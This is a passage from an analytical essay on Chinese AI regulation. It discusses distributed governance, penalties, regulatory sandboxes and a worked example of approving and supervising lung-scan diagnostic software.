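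Jiang Xiaojuan (2025) goes further in *分布式AI治理* ("Distributed AI governance"), arguing that regulators understand particular settings much less well than the organisations working in them, and that centralised rules take too long to form. Companies and others with similar aims should therefore set up communities with shared rules, which they would enforce partly through technology. Reputation, competition and professional opinion would encourage them to join. Jiang would reserve state regulation for serious safety and ethical problems. This approach is weakest when a company gains from staying outside, since a vendor of cheap, careless software may have no reputation to lose. Under Song's scheme, such a vendor would still have legal duties. Song admits, however, that his fixed grades and formulas leave less for regulators and companies to negotiate, which may hinder cooperation between them.

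Penalties come near the top of the pyramid, after persuasion and milder measures have failed. Song says little about their size. The legal rank of China's present rules limits the penalties they can carry. Haldanes notes that breaking lower-tier rules leads to civil or administrative penalties but not directly to criminal liability. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. A Chinese statute could set heavier penalties than agency rules can.

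### Sandboxes

Sandboxes, which are supervised trials before a product's full release, are central to Xu and Zhang's proposals, though Song's article does not discuss them. Xu and Zhang see them as a way to overcome the information problem. Companies usually hide risks because they fear the consequences of reporting them, but in a sandbox they gain by revealing risks early. Officials can also watch the system run and adjust the rules. Xu and Zhang recommend starting in industries where AI is already well established and demand for clear rules is strong.

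The EU Act spares sandbox participants administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable to anyone their experiment injures. Xu and Zhang overstate this protection when they describe it as excusing companies from responsibility for damage because it shields them from administrative penalties. A Chinese sandbox should keep companies liable in the same way, or patients and road users would have to bear the harm from other people's experiments. Xu and Zhang also warn that companies may use their superior knowledge to bend the standards in their own favour, and they suggest bringing in outside auditors.

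### Software that reads lung scans

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a program that marks nodules on chest scans and suggests whether they are cancerous. China's medical device regulation, one of Song's main examples, already sorts such products by risk. Class I devices need only a filing, while Classes II and III need registration, a form of licence. Under 2021 guidance from the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), the drug and device regulator, software that offers diagnostic advice falls in Class III if its algorithm is not yet well established in medicine. The company would then have to convince the NMPA that the program is safe and effective before selling it.

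Other agencies supervise the program's use. Health authorities oversee the hospitals and doctors, and their rules on online consultations forbid AI from replacing doctors. Scans linked to a patient are sensitive personal information, so the Personal Information Protection Law requires anyone handling them to first assess the effect on patients. The CAC coordinates enforcement of that law. The police supervise the security of the hospital's network. The generative AI measures exempt services that are not offered to the public, so a tool for hospital staff would probably be exempt even if it used a language model to draft reports. If the company put the same model into an app for patients, it might also need a CAC filing.

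With so many authorities involved, it helps to have one company that is responsible for the product. Mao and Sun (2021) proposed that the holder of the marketing authorisation bear first responsibility for AI diagnostic products, supported by requirements for transparent and explainable algorithms. The NMPA and an injured patient would then know which company to approach first. The proposal is less helpful if the program worked as approved but the hospital used it on children when the company had tested it only on adults.

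Song's approach would change little about the approval itself, which resembles the system he praises, but it would have more effect on the requirements other agencies could add. If the NMPA has already tested how often the program misses tumours, a second permit from an AI regulator for the same risk would be hard to defend under proportionality. A CAC check on how the company handles patients' data would be easier to justify because it concerns a different risk. The Model Law could require two permits for the same risk if its negative list included diagnostic software. The EU Act, as enacted in 2024, avoids this duplication by building the AI requirements into the safety assessment that the device must already undergo.

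Under his approach, regulators would also inspect a vendor less often after the sale if it had good internal controls and few recorded failures, and more often if it ignored hospitals' reports of missed tumours. Health officials and the NMPA would have to share those reports, because hospitals see the mistakes first.

Updates are the hardest part to regulate. Suppose the company retrains the program on new scans every few months. Under the device regulation, substantial changes that may affect safety or effectiveness need fresh approval, while others need only a filing or a report. Song mentions a similar system for changes in drug manufacturing. This tiered approach suits software better than a permanent licence. But retraining can make a program more accurate overall while making it less accurate for some patients, such as those with scarred lungs. The company would have to test each version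 on such groups to know whether the change needed approval, and the regulator would have to tell it in advance which groups to test.
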